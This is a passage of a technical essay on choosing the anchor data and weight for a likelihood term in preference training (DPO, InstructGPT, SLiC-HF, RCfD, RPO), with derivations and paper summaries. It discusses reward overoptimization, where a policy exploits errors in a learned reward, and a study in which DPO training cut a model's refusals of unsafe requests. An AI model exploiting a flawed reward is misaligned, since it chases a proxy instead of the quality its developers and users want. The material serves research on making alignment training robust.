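# Choosing the data and the weight for a likelihood term in preference training

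## What the likelihood term does, and what has to be chosen

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and its developers have usually fine-tuned it on example answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raises the probability the model gives to those answers. Preference training uses comparisons instead. Developers collect two responses to the same prompt, and a person or another model marks the better one. The two form a preference pair, made up of a chosen response and a rejected response. The usual reason for using comparisons, given in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), is that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

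Many recipes add the supervised loss back alongside the preference loss. This second term keeps the likelihood of a fixed set of responses, the anchor data, high so that the model does not exploit errors in the learned preference signal. Anyone who adds the term has to choose which responses to anchor on and how much weight to give them, and both choices depend on what the preference loss does on its own.

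### The learned reward and the reference policy

Most methods assume that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards. In the Bradley-Terry model that probability is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one unit gives 73%. The classical pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to compared pairs of responses and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well on it.

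The fitted reward tends to be accurate for responses that resemble the pairs it was trained on and unreliable elsewhere, so a model that trains hard against it will drift toward responses that the reward overrates. Past some point the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls, which is called overoptimization. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, trace it to the tuned model's responses moving away from the training data, combined with uncertainty about human preferences for those responses.

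The standard defence ties the model to its own starting point, the reference policy π_ref. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model seen as a probability distribution over responses.) The training objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the model's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the model produces responses that the reference policy rarely would. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact optimum, which is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(x, y)/β). If one response has a reward one unit higher than another, the optimal policy with β = 1 multiplies the reference policy's odds of the better response over the other by e, about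 2.7. With β = 0.1 it multiplies them by e¹⁰, about 22,000.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Since the optimum expresses the policy in terms of the reward, one can turn the formula round and express the reward in terms of the policy: up to a constant for each prompt, r equals β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Rafailov and colleagues put this into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the constant cancels, and obtain a loss on the language model itself. With y_c for the chosen and y_r for the rejected response, it reads

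$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad m=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi(y_r)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r)}\right)$$

The margin m is β times the increase, relative to the reference policy, in the log-probability gap between the two responses, so β converts log-probability into reward. If labellers would prefer y_c nine times out of ten, the model needs m = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 to represent that preference. The gap then has to widen by 2.2 nats (units of natural logarithm) at β = 1 and by 22 nats at β = 0.1. A smaller β therefore lets the model move further from the reference policy, as it does in the RLHF objective. In practice, most datasets have a single label per pair, and the loss on such a pair keeps falling however large m becomes.

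Papers differ on whether a larger β strengthens or weakens the KL penalty. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, define β as the inverse of the KL penalty's coefficient, but two neighbouring equations in their paper place it on opposite sides of the reward. They also describe a problem they call premature satisfaction, in which the gradient shrinks while the model still prefers the rejected response. For example, suppose β = 1, the reference policy's log-probability gap on a pair is −3 (it strongly favours the rejected response), and the trained model's gap is −1. Then m = 2, and the factor σ(−m) that scales the gradient has shrunk to 0.119.

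### Why the chosen response can become less likely

The margin m depends only on how much training has widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so the loss can fall even as the chosen response becomes less likely. In an invented example, training moves the chosen response's log-probability from −40 to −55 and the rejected response's from −42 to −90. The gap grows from 2 to 35, so at β = 0.1 the margin is 3.3 and the loss on the pair drops from 0.69 to 0.04, although the chosen response has become about three million times less likely.

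When the total probability of the two responses in a pair falls, other responses must become more likely. Liu and colleagues show how this can do harm with an example of three possible responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the dataset holds one pair, in which a beats b. Any policy with π(b) = 0 minimizes the DPO loss, whatever probability it gives a. One such policy gives a and c probability 0.5 each. Its expected true reward is 0.5, against 0.675 for the reference policy, so fitting a correct label perfectly has made the model worse. The KL penalty does not prevent this, because DPO applies it only through the log-ratios of the responses in the pairs, and c is not in any pair.

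Real models behave this way too. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report DPO pushing the probabilities of both responses toward zero, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that the average likelihood of chosen responses falls on both training and held-out test data. The most detailed study, *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), calls the effect likelihood displacement. In its experiments with a single prompt and one-token answers, training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, and training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01. In the OLMo-1B case, "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

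Their explanation is that, for a single-token answer, an update favours tokens whose internal vectors align with the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. When the two answers are close in meaning, the subtraction can remove much of what their vectors share, and the remaining vector may point in an unrelated or opposite direction.

How much displacement matters depends on which responses gain the probability. Razin and colleagues call it benign when those responses are as good as the chosen one, and they concede that DPO's record on general instruction-following suggests it often is. In a counterexample, they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, with response pairs sampled from the model itself. Both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts, and training cut the refusal rate on those same training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding a supervised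 likelihood term prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose two responses were least alike in the model's internal representation worked better still, so in this case the likelihood term was a workable fix for a problem in the data.

Some of the fall in the likelihood of the chosen responses is expected mathematically and need not signal a fault. *From r to Q* (2024) starts from the fact that the average of β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over samples from the reference policy equals −β·KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative whenever π differs from π_ref. Developers often build the reference policy by fine-tuning on the chosen responses. To the extent that this succeeds, the chosen responses are samples from the reference policy, so their log-likelihood must fall on average. In the paper's runs on Reddit summaries, the likelihood declines after SFT on the chosen responses and shows little trend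 without that step.

The fall does not happen in every case. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) finds that it depends on the model's capacity, how the reference policy was initialized, and the size and composition of the data. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), to first order, a DPO step raises a response's likelihood when the response truly wins its comparisons more often than the current model implies, and lowers it otherwise. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, that the exact practical impact of displacement is not well known. That seems right for chat quality, but the refusal experiment is hard to dismiss.

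### The added term and the distribution behind it

The remedy at issue adds the supervised loss to the preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[-\log\pi(y)\big]$$

The second part is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, which papers also call the SFT loss. Here q is the distribution that the anchor data come from, and λ is the anchor weight. A short calculation shows what the term does. Add and subtract log q(y) inside the average:

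$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[-\log\pi(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[-\log q(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}\right]=H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

H(q) is the entropy of the anchor distribution, which measures how varied it is. It does not depend on the model, so it contributes nothing to the gradient, and minimizing the NLL term is the same as minimizing KL(q‖π). The choice of anchor data therefore determines the distribution that training pulls the model toward. A raw NLL value can mislead because it includes H(q), so a varied anchor gives a high loss even when the model matches it perfectly.

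The identity applies to the whole distribution q, but a real dataset often has one anchor response per prompt. If the model memorizes those responses, the term can fall below H(q) on the training set. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) identifies overfitting as a risk when the NLL term dominates.

KL(q‖π) is the forward KL divergence, with the anchor distribution first. The penalty in the RLHF objective, KL(π‖π_ref), is a reverse KL divergence, with the model first. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) treats the chosen and rejected responses as two distributions, π_w and π_l, and rewrites the DPO objective as KL(π‖π_w) − KL(π‖π_l) + β·KL(π‖π_ref), where all three terms are reverse KL divergences. An NLL term on the chosen responses adds KL(π_w‖π), a forward KL divergence that the preference loss lacks, even though the data are the same.

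Four kinds of anchor data are in use, and each implies a different q. The last column of the table gives the distance KL(q‖π_ref) at the start of training.

| Anchor data | Distribution the model is pulled toward | Distance from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the reference policy | The reference policy itself | 0 |
| The model's own checked answers | The reference policy restricted to answers that pass the check | −ln(pass rate) |
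| Chosen responses | The winners of the comparisons | At most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if both responses are reference samples; otherwise no fixed limit |
| Human-written text | Whatever people wrote for these prompts | No fixed limit |

If the likelihood term uses samples from the reference policy, its expected gradient is zero at the start of training, and it resists change only after the policy has moved away from the reference. Up to a constant, this term is the quantity that *From r to Q* shows must rise during DPO. Liu and colleagues mention the initial model's responses as a possible anchor, but their experiments use the chosen responses, with a weight tied to β.

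With checked answers, if a model solves a problem in a quarter of its attempts, keeping only the correct attempts multiplies the probability of each by four and sets the rest to zero. The anchor then lies ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats from the reference policy. This pull is modest, and it can only favour answers the model already finds with some frequency. If the developers draw the samples from a later version of the model, that version replaces the reference policy in the calculation.

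If both responses in a pair are independent samples from one source, picking the winner can at most double the probability of any response. This is because the probability that y is chosen is twice its probability under the source, times its chance of beating a fresh sample, which is at most one. The chosen responses are then a mildly improved version of the source's output. However, the pairs in public preference datasets often come from other models, so the chosen responses can be very different from anything the reference policy would produce, and can also be worse.

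Human-written text has no built-in connection to the model. A hypothetical average difference of 0.3 nats per token adds up to 60 nats over a 200-token response.

### Forward and reverse KL on three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. In the human-written anchor data, half the responses are A, half are C, and none are B. The entropy of this anchor is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. We can compare three models on this example.

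| Model | π(A), π(B), π(C) | NLL on the anchor | Forward KL, anchor to model | Reverse KL, model to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged reference policy | 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 2.558 | 1.865 | 0 |
| Collapsed onto A | 0.99, 0.009, 0.001 | 3.459 | 2.766 | 0.460 |
| Moved toward C | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.857 | 0.164 | 2.113 |

In each row the NLL is the forward KL plus 0.693, as the identity requires. The two divergences rank the collapsed model and the one moved toward C differently. Forward KL is larger for the first, and reverse KL is larger for the second. The collapsed model has a high forward KL because it almost never produces C, which makes up half the anchor. Its reverse KL is low because the reference policy often produces A, and even a total collapse onto A would give a reverse KL of only −ln 0.60 ≈ 0.51. The model moved toward C has a low forward KL because it covers the anchor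 well, but its reverse KL is high because the reference policy produces C only once in a hundred tries.

The gradients differ in the same way. A language model turns a score for each option into probabilities, and the push from forward KL on a response's score is its anchor probability minus its model probability. For C in the collapsed model, that is 0.499. The push from reverse KL is about 0.003, some 180 times weaker, because reverse KL weights every response by how often the model produces it. Once the model almost never produces a response, the reverse KL penalty does little to bring it back, while an NLL term that includes the response still pushes its score up at close to full strength.

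The strength of that pull does not depend on whether C is a good answer. The numbers in the table would be the same even if people wrote C out of habit and readers disliked it.

### Why the weight needs care

The DPO gradient shrinks as m grows, while the weight λ on the NLL term stays fixed. Cho and colleagues drew contour maps of the combined loss for one pair where the reference policy gives the chosen response probability 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. With λ at 0.01 or 0.1, the map resembled that of plain DPO, whose loss is lowest where the rejected response's probability approaches zero, regardless of the chosen response's probability. At λ = 1 the minimum was where one would want it, and at λ = 10 the loss pulled the model far from the reference policy. These maps cover only one pair, so the λ values should not be carried over to a training run.

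On full models, the same addition can help or hurt. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DPO with and without an SFT term on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The term raised the win rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 91.67% to 93.52%, but lowered that of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 94.66% to 92.15% and that of OLMo-7B-SFT from 79.63% to 66.50%.

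Reported weights are also hard to interpret without knowing how the code treats length. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and the standard DPO loss uses that sum. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) attributes a bias toward long responses to this choice. Some versions divide by length instead. One DPO set-up in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) normalizes each log-ratio this way and uses β = 5.0, equivalent to 0.025 on the summed scale for a 200-token response. The NLL term can likewise be summed, adding −log π over all the tokens of the anchor response, or per-token, dividing that total by the number of tokens. For a 200-token response, λ = 1 on the summed loss is as strong as λ = 200 on the per-token loss, so two recipes with the same reported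 λ can differ in strength by a factor of hundreds. Because this factor changes with the length of each response, no single constant converts one form into the other across a dataset.

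## Human-written text as the anchor: InstructGPT, SLiC-HF and demonstration-guided training

The early recipes used human-written text as anchor data. OpenAI's InstructGPT (March 2022) used ordinary pretraining text, while Google's SLiC (October 2022) and SLiC-HF (May 2023) used human-written answers to the task. Later work used such demonstrations in other ways, first as a target for the reward and then as chosen responses in preference pairs.

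### InstructGPT's pretraining mix

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the RLHF pipeline to GPT-3, with supervised fine-tuning on contractors' demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and a reward model fitted to rankings of outputs for 33,000. For the last step, on 31,000 customer prompts, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to maximize

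$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

The first part is the usual RLHF objective, with the fine-tuned model as the reference policy. In the second part, z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data. With the sign reversed, this part is an NLL term with anchor weight γ. The paper calls the full version PPO-ptx and the version with γ = 0 PPO, and "InstructGPT" normally refers to the full version. Both β and γ are meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward would halve their effective strength.

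Unusually, the anchor passages here do not answer any of the prompts in the preference data. By the forward KL identity, minimizing the term pulls the model toward pretraining text in general, but it does not directly train the model to answer a customer.

Ouyang and colleagues added the likelihood term to recover lost abilities. After plain PPO, the model scored below GPT-3 on public benchmarks for reading comprehension (SQuADv2 and DROP), choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. The paper tried two remedies separately, using SQuADv2 and DROP as the test cases and tracking the reward on validation prompts.

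- Raising γ worked. At one setting the losses on both benchmarks disappeared and the validation reward hardly fell.
- Raising β did not. The validation reward dropped significantly, and neither benchmark fully recovered at any setting.
- Measuring the KL penalty against the original GPT-3 instead of the fine-tuned model gave similar results to raising β in the ordinary way.

A plausible reason is that the two terms average over different text. The KL penalty averages over the model's own responses to customer prompts. About 57% of the prompts in the dataset asked for open-ended generation or brainstorming, and only about 18% of customer use was classification or question answering. A larger β therefore mainly constrains the model on the prompts where it is trained for reward, and affects reading comprehension only indirectly, through shared parameters. Using GPT-3 as the reference leaves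 those prompts and responses unchanged, which would explain why it helped so little. The likelihood term averages over pretraining text, which is far more varied and includes passages that resemble the benchmarks.

In the final models, mixing in pretraining data reduced the performance losses on every dataset and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but scores on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation stayed below GPT-3's.

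Any loss in true quality is harder to judge, because the validation reward is itself the learned reward. Human comparisons are better evidence. Labellers' preferences changed little when the pretraining mix was added, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on prompts customers had submitted to the older GPT-3 models. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, the smallest PPO-ptx model (1.3 billion parameters) scored slightly below a GPT-3 model of the same size, while the other PPO models improved. This single exception is not enough evidence to blame the anchor.

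InstructGPT is thus good evidence that an anchor can protect skills that the preference data do not cover. It is much weaker evidence that an anchor can protect against errors in the learned reward, because Ouyang and colleagues used the KL penalty for that and did not test whether the pretraining mix also helped.

### SLiC: human-written targets against the starting model

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) predates the use of human preferences in this kind of loss. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, started from a weakness of ordinary fine-tuning. Most datasets hold one human-written answer per input, so a fine-tuned model gives plausible answers high probability but often ranks them badly. Their remedy was to have the fine-tuned model generate several candidates for each training input, score each candidate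 by its similarity to the human-written target (measured in the model's own internal representations), and then train the model to give the more similar candidate of a pair a higher likelihood. In its best-performing form the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi(y_{+})+\log\pi(y_{-})\big)+\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{reg}}$$

where y₊ is the candidate closer to the target, y₋ is the other one, and δ is a margin. (The paper writes β for this margin, which has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.) Human text enters twice, as the yardstick that ranks the candidates and as the material for the regularizer.

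Unlike DPO, the ranking loss pushes on both candidates with constant strength until the better one is ahead by δ nats, then stops. Zhao and colleagues set δ = 10 for their final models. If the better candidate starts 2 nats ahead, the pair contributes no gradient once the gap has widened by 8 nats. At that point, DPO with β = 0.1 would have a margin of only 0.8, and its gradient would still be at 62% of its starting value. The cutoff at δ limits how far a single pair can drive the model, but the model can still reach it by making both candidates less likely.

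The paper compares two forms of L_reg. One is cross-entropy on the human-written target, which is the NLL term. The other is a token-by-token KL divergence between the model being trained and the fine-tuned starting model along the same target. Here the human text supplies only the contexts, and the starting model supplies the distribution to match. The printed KL formula includes only the probability of the observed token. As written, it is lowest when the model gives that token about 37% of its starting probability, so the code presumably sums over the whole vocabulary, as a KL divergence should.

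Zhao and colleagues ran the comparison with a 500-million-parameter model on four summarization datasets. They scored the output with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases it shares with the human-written summary. The gains below are relative to the fine-tuned model.

| Regularizer | Average gain in ROUGE | ROUGE-1 on RedditTIFU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.48% | 30.73 |
| Cross-entropy on human targets | 4.06% | 29.96 |
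| KL to the starting model | 4.09% | 30.73 |

About 85% of the gain remained without any regularizer. The human-written anchor added only about 0.6 percentage points, even though the metric rewards resemblance to human-written summaries and so should have favoured it. On RedditTIFU, where people summarize their own posts in widely varying styles and lengths, the cross-entropy version had a lower ROUGE-1 score than the unregularized model. The KL version has the same three ROUGE scores on that dataset as the unregularized model, which suggests either a copying error or a KL term too weak to affect the results there. The 0.03-point difference between the two regularizers is uninformative.

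It makes sense that the two performed about equally, because the starting model had already been trained on these targets with the same cross-entropy loss. To the extent that fine-tuning had converged, training on the fine-tuning data again approximately anchors the model to its starting point, much as the KL penalty does. It would pull the model in a new direction only if fine-tuning had stopped well short of fitting the data.

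The choice of starting checkpoint mattered more than the regularizer. When Zhao and colleagues started from the fine-tuned checkpoint with the best held-out perplexity (the exponential of the per-token NLL), calibration gave a gain of 4.93%, compared with 3.96% for the checkpoint with the best ROUGE. InstructGPT reports a contrary result. Its supervised models began to overfit the demonstrations after one epoch, as measured by validation loss, but further epochs improved both the reward model's score and human ratings. The two results may both be right, since one comes from summaries scored by word overlap and the other from chat answers scored by people, but they show that the likelihood of held-out human text is not a general measure of quality.

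Zhao and colleagues chose the KL regularizer for their final two-billion-parameter models. They held the product of the learning rate and λ at 10⁻⁵ and searched over the learning rate. Under plain gradient descent, this keeps the regularizer's step the same size while the step from the ranking loss varies. The selected learning rates imply λ = 1 on five datasets, about 3.3 on one and 10 on the remaining two. The best relative weight varied by up to a factor of ten across tasks, even with the same model and loss. Both regularizers are sums over tokens, and the targets averaged only 10 to 50 words, so the same values of λ would give the regularizer much more weight on a long chat answer.

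### SLiC-HF: the same loss with human preferences

SLiC-HF replaced the similarity score with human judgments. The loss appears in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, as the ranking loss with margin δ plus the standard SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi(y_c)+\log\pi(y_r)\big)-\lambda\log\pi(y_{\mathrm{target}})$$

The pair now consists of a chosen and a rejected response, either taken directly from human comparisons or labelled by a reward model trained on those comparisons. The regularization target y_target is the answer from the supervised dataset. For summarization, this is the summary a Reddit user wrote for their own post, which may be worse than what the model can already write.

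The SLiC-HF loss has no reference policy and no KL coefficient. Its ranking term depends only on the current gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, while DPO's margin also depends on the gap under the reference policy. Only the likelihood term ties the model to its starting point, so λ alone controls how strongly the model is held there, a role that β and λ share in a DPO recipe with a likelihood term.

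The balance between the two parts also changes during training. Before a pair reaches the margin, the ranking loss pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, each with strength 1, while the NLL term pushes the log-probability of the target up with strength λ. With λ = 1 on the summed scale, the human-written summary gets as strong a push as the chosen one. After the pair reaches the margin, only the NLL term still has a gradient. If training continues, it keeps fitting the human-written summaries, and the ranking loss acts only when a pair falls back below the margin.

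The target also need not overlap with either response in the pair. If the chosen response becomes less likely, the NLL term helps only indirectly, to the extent that raising the probability of the human-written summary also raises that of similar text.

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) evaluated SLiC-HF on TL;DR, the Reddit summarization task, with automatic and human judgments. It improved significantly on supervised fine-tuning and was competitive with an earlier PPO implementation of RLHF, while being simpler to implement, easier to tune and needing less compute. They also showed that the training can use comparisons collected for a different model. The model being trained may then assign low probability to both responses in a pair, so a target it has already learned to produce is a natural anchor. These results show that the loss works with a human-written anchor, but they do not separate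 the anchor's contribution from that of the ranking loss. The earlier SLiC ablation is more direct evidence on the anchor's contribution, which was small there.

### Matching the reward of demonstrations

An NLL term asks for the demonstration itself, token by token. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, take only one number from each demonstration: its score under the reward model. Their method, Reward Calibration from Demonstration (RCfD), gives the model the reward

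$$R_{\mathrm{RCfD}}(x,y)=-\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_d)\big)^2$$

for a response y, where y_d is the demonstration for the same prompt. Training with PPO then maximizes this quantity in place of r. If the demonstration scores 4, a response that scores 1 receives −9 and a response that scores 6 receives −4. Overshooting is penalized in the same way as undershooting, so the model gains nothing from finding text that the reward model overrates.

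It helps to split the expected penalty for one prompt into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y_d))^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-r(x,y_d)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The first part is zero when the model's average reward equals the demonstration's, and the second is zero when all the model's responses to the prompt get the same reward. Both parts depend only on rewards, so two responses with the same reward are equally good under this objective, however different they are from each other and from the demonstration.

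RCfD avoids several difficulties of an NLL term. It never pulls the model toward a particular text that the model would almost never write. It needs no anchor weight, and Rita and colleagues ran it without a KL penalty. It also trains on the model's own samples, so it can correct errors that build up over a long response. Supervised training only shows the model continuations of human-written prefixes, so mistakes can accumulate when the model has to continue its own text (exposure bias).

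However, the method needs a reward model as well as a demonstration for every training prompt. If the reward model scores some bad text as highly as the demonstration, the objective does nothing to discourage that text. The objective also doesn't reward the model for scoring higher than the demonstration, even if it could.

Rita and colleagues tested RCfD on three tasks. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model continued Wikipedia articles, and the reward was the average per-token log-likelihood of the continuation under a frozen copy of the model. Maximizing that reward directly produced repetitive text with an average log-likelihood of −0.19, against −1.95 for human-written continuations. Supervised fine-tuning on the human continuations barely reduced the exposure bias. RCfD's continuations averaged −1.94, and the share that a judge model classified as human-written rose from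 20% for the starting model to 33%. However, adjusting how the starting model samples tokens also gave 33%, so this task mainly illustrates how RCfD works.

In the second use, the model continued a positive movie review from its first ten tokens, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. In the table, success is the share of reviews that the judge model labeled positive, and naturalness is the share it labeled human-written.

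| Training | Average reward | Success | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 2.01 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Starting model | 1.10 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| SFT on the demonstrations | 1.58 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| PPO, β = 0 | 2.96 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| PPO, β = 0.1 | 2.52 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| PPO, β = 0.3 | 2.01 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| RCfD | 1.97 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

PPO without a KL penalty clearly overoptimizes, getting the highest reward but producing almost no natural text. RCfD prevents this and beats supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. PPO with β = 0.1 is slightly better than RCfD on both of the judge's measures, so RCfD's advantage is that it avoids the search for β. Rita and colleagues consider predictability its main advantage, and they caution that the wording of the judge's prompts strongly affects its scores.

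The last task was summarizing Reddit posts with Alpaca, an instruction-tuned seven-billion-parameter model. The demonstrations were the preferred summaries from pairs of generated ones, not human-written text. Supervised fine-tuning on them matched their length well (44 tokens on average against 40) but gave an average reward of 0.03, below the starting model's 0.45 and far below the demonstrations' 4.14. RCfD reached 4.17. PPO with no KL penalty scored 5.64, and the judge rated its summaries as highly as any, so overoptimization was not a visible problem in this task.

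RCfD's summaries were also 138 tokens long. The preference score did not reflect how short the demonstrations were, whereas an NLL term would have taught the model this without anyone specifying it. Rita and colleagues then added length as a second reward, put both rewards on a common scale, and matched them to the demonstrations. The average length fell to 39 tokens at a reward of 4.23. An ordinary weighted sum of the two rewards came close, with 50 tokens and 4.68, after a search for the right weight. Reward matching thus replaces choosing λ with choosing which properties to score.

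The paper does not test PPO with an added NLL term. Its supervised baseline shows what copying the demonstrations achieves alone, so the advantage of reward matching over a combined loss is argued from the form of the objective, not measured.

### Expert speech as the chosen response

Text-to-speech systems are another place to test demonstrations, because many of them are language models that predict audio tokens, and recordings of human speakers are plentiful. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (October 2026), Vu, Zhao and Wang trained two such systems, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS, on expert speech that was either recorded from people or produced by a stronger synthesizer, Qwen3-TTS. They used four preference losses, with expert speech as the chosen response and the system's own output as the rejected one, and no separate demonstration or NLL term.

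Two of those losses do contain something close to a likelihood term. In APO-zero, a variant of Anchored Preference Optimization, the loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=1-\sigma(u_c)+\sigma(u_r),\qquad u=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

with u_c for the chosen and u_r for the rejected response. The push on the log-probability of the chosen response is βσ(u_c)(1 − σ(u_c)), which equals β/4 at the start. With β = 0.1 the loss begins like a summed NLL term on the expert speech with λ = 0.025, and the push fades as u_c moves away from zero. It does not depend on the rejected response, whereas the DPO loss stops pushing the chosen response up once the rejected one has become sufficiently unlikely. Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA) also acts on the two responses separately, and its loss is lowest when u_c = ln 2. At β = 0.1 that means a rise of about 6.9 nats in the log-probability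 of the whole utterance.

The likelihoods changed as these formulas suggest. When CosyVoice was trained on human recordings at β = 0.1, the log-likelihood of expert speech fell by 0.348 nats per token under DPO but rose by 0.083 under APO-zero and 0.033 under NCA. Lowering β to 0.01 raised DPO's word error rate, the proportion of words that a speech recognizer gets wrong, from 4.59% to 29.78%. The rates for APO-zero and NCA stayed between 3.67% and 3.77%, slightly better than CosyVoice's 3.87% before this training.

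Vu and colleagues found cases that contradict the idea that the benefit comes from raising the likelihood of expert speech. All the runs in the table use β = 0.1 and the full expert utterance as the chosen response.

| System and expert source | Loss | Change in expert log-likelihood, nats per token | Word error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, human recordings | DPO | −0.348 | 3.87% → 4.59% |
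| CosyVoice, human recordings | APO-zero | +0.083 | 3.87% → 3.73% |
| CosyVoice, synthetic speech | DPO | −0.318 | 3.87% → 3.27% |
| GPT-SoVITS, human recordings | APO-zero | +0.138 | 9.50% → 11.78% |

With synthetic expert speech, DPO made the expert utterances less likely and the output more intelligible. With GPT-SoVITS, APO-zero made the recordings more likely and the output less intelligible on this test set, although the result improved on a second one, from 4.27% to 3.83%. Most of these results come from single runs without significance tests, so small differences mean little. But the largest effects are enough to show that fitting the demonstrations better doesn't always improve the output, and that the output can improve even when the fit gets worse.

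Part of the trouble may be that encoding degrades some of the demonstrations before the model trains on them. Each system has to convert the expert speech into its own sound tokens, and this step removed most of the human recordings' advantage in intelligibility over CosyVoice's own output. The Qwen3-TTS speech kept its advantage, with an error rate of 2.7% before encoding and 2.9% after.

Vu and colleagues also tried moving the model toward the expert gradually. In the first phase, the chosen response was the beginning of the expert utterance followed by the system's own continuation. In the second, it was the full expert utterance. For CosyVoice with synthetic speech and DPO, the first phase cut the error rate from 3.91% to 3.19% on a pool of 1,000 utterances, and the second raised it to 4.23%. The full expert targets may not have caused the increase, because the second phase also refreshed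 the rejected responses and reset the optimizer. Training on the full expert utterances from the start gave 3.30%, even though it moved the model further from its starting point than the two phases did (0.391 against 0.265 nats per token of KL divergence, measured on the expert utterances).

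## Regularized Preference Optimization: chosen responses, with a weight tied to the KL coefficient

InstructGPT and SLiC settled their anchors by judgement and their weights by search. Liu and colleagues derive the likelihood term from an argument about how a learned reward goes wrong, and the derivation restricts both choices. Their method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y)\big]$$

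Regularized Preference Optimization adds an NLL term to DPO. The anchor distribution is a baseline policy π_base, and the anchor weight is λ = ηβ. In the paper's experiments, π_base is the distribution of chosen responses.

### From a worst-case reward to a likelihood term

Many reward functions fit a finite set of comparisons about equally well and still disagree about responses unlike anything in the data. Instead of trusting the best-fitting one, Liu and colleagues score each policy under the least favourable reward that still fits the data reasonably well:

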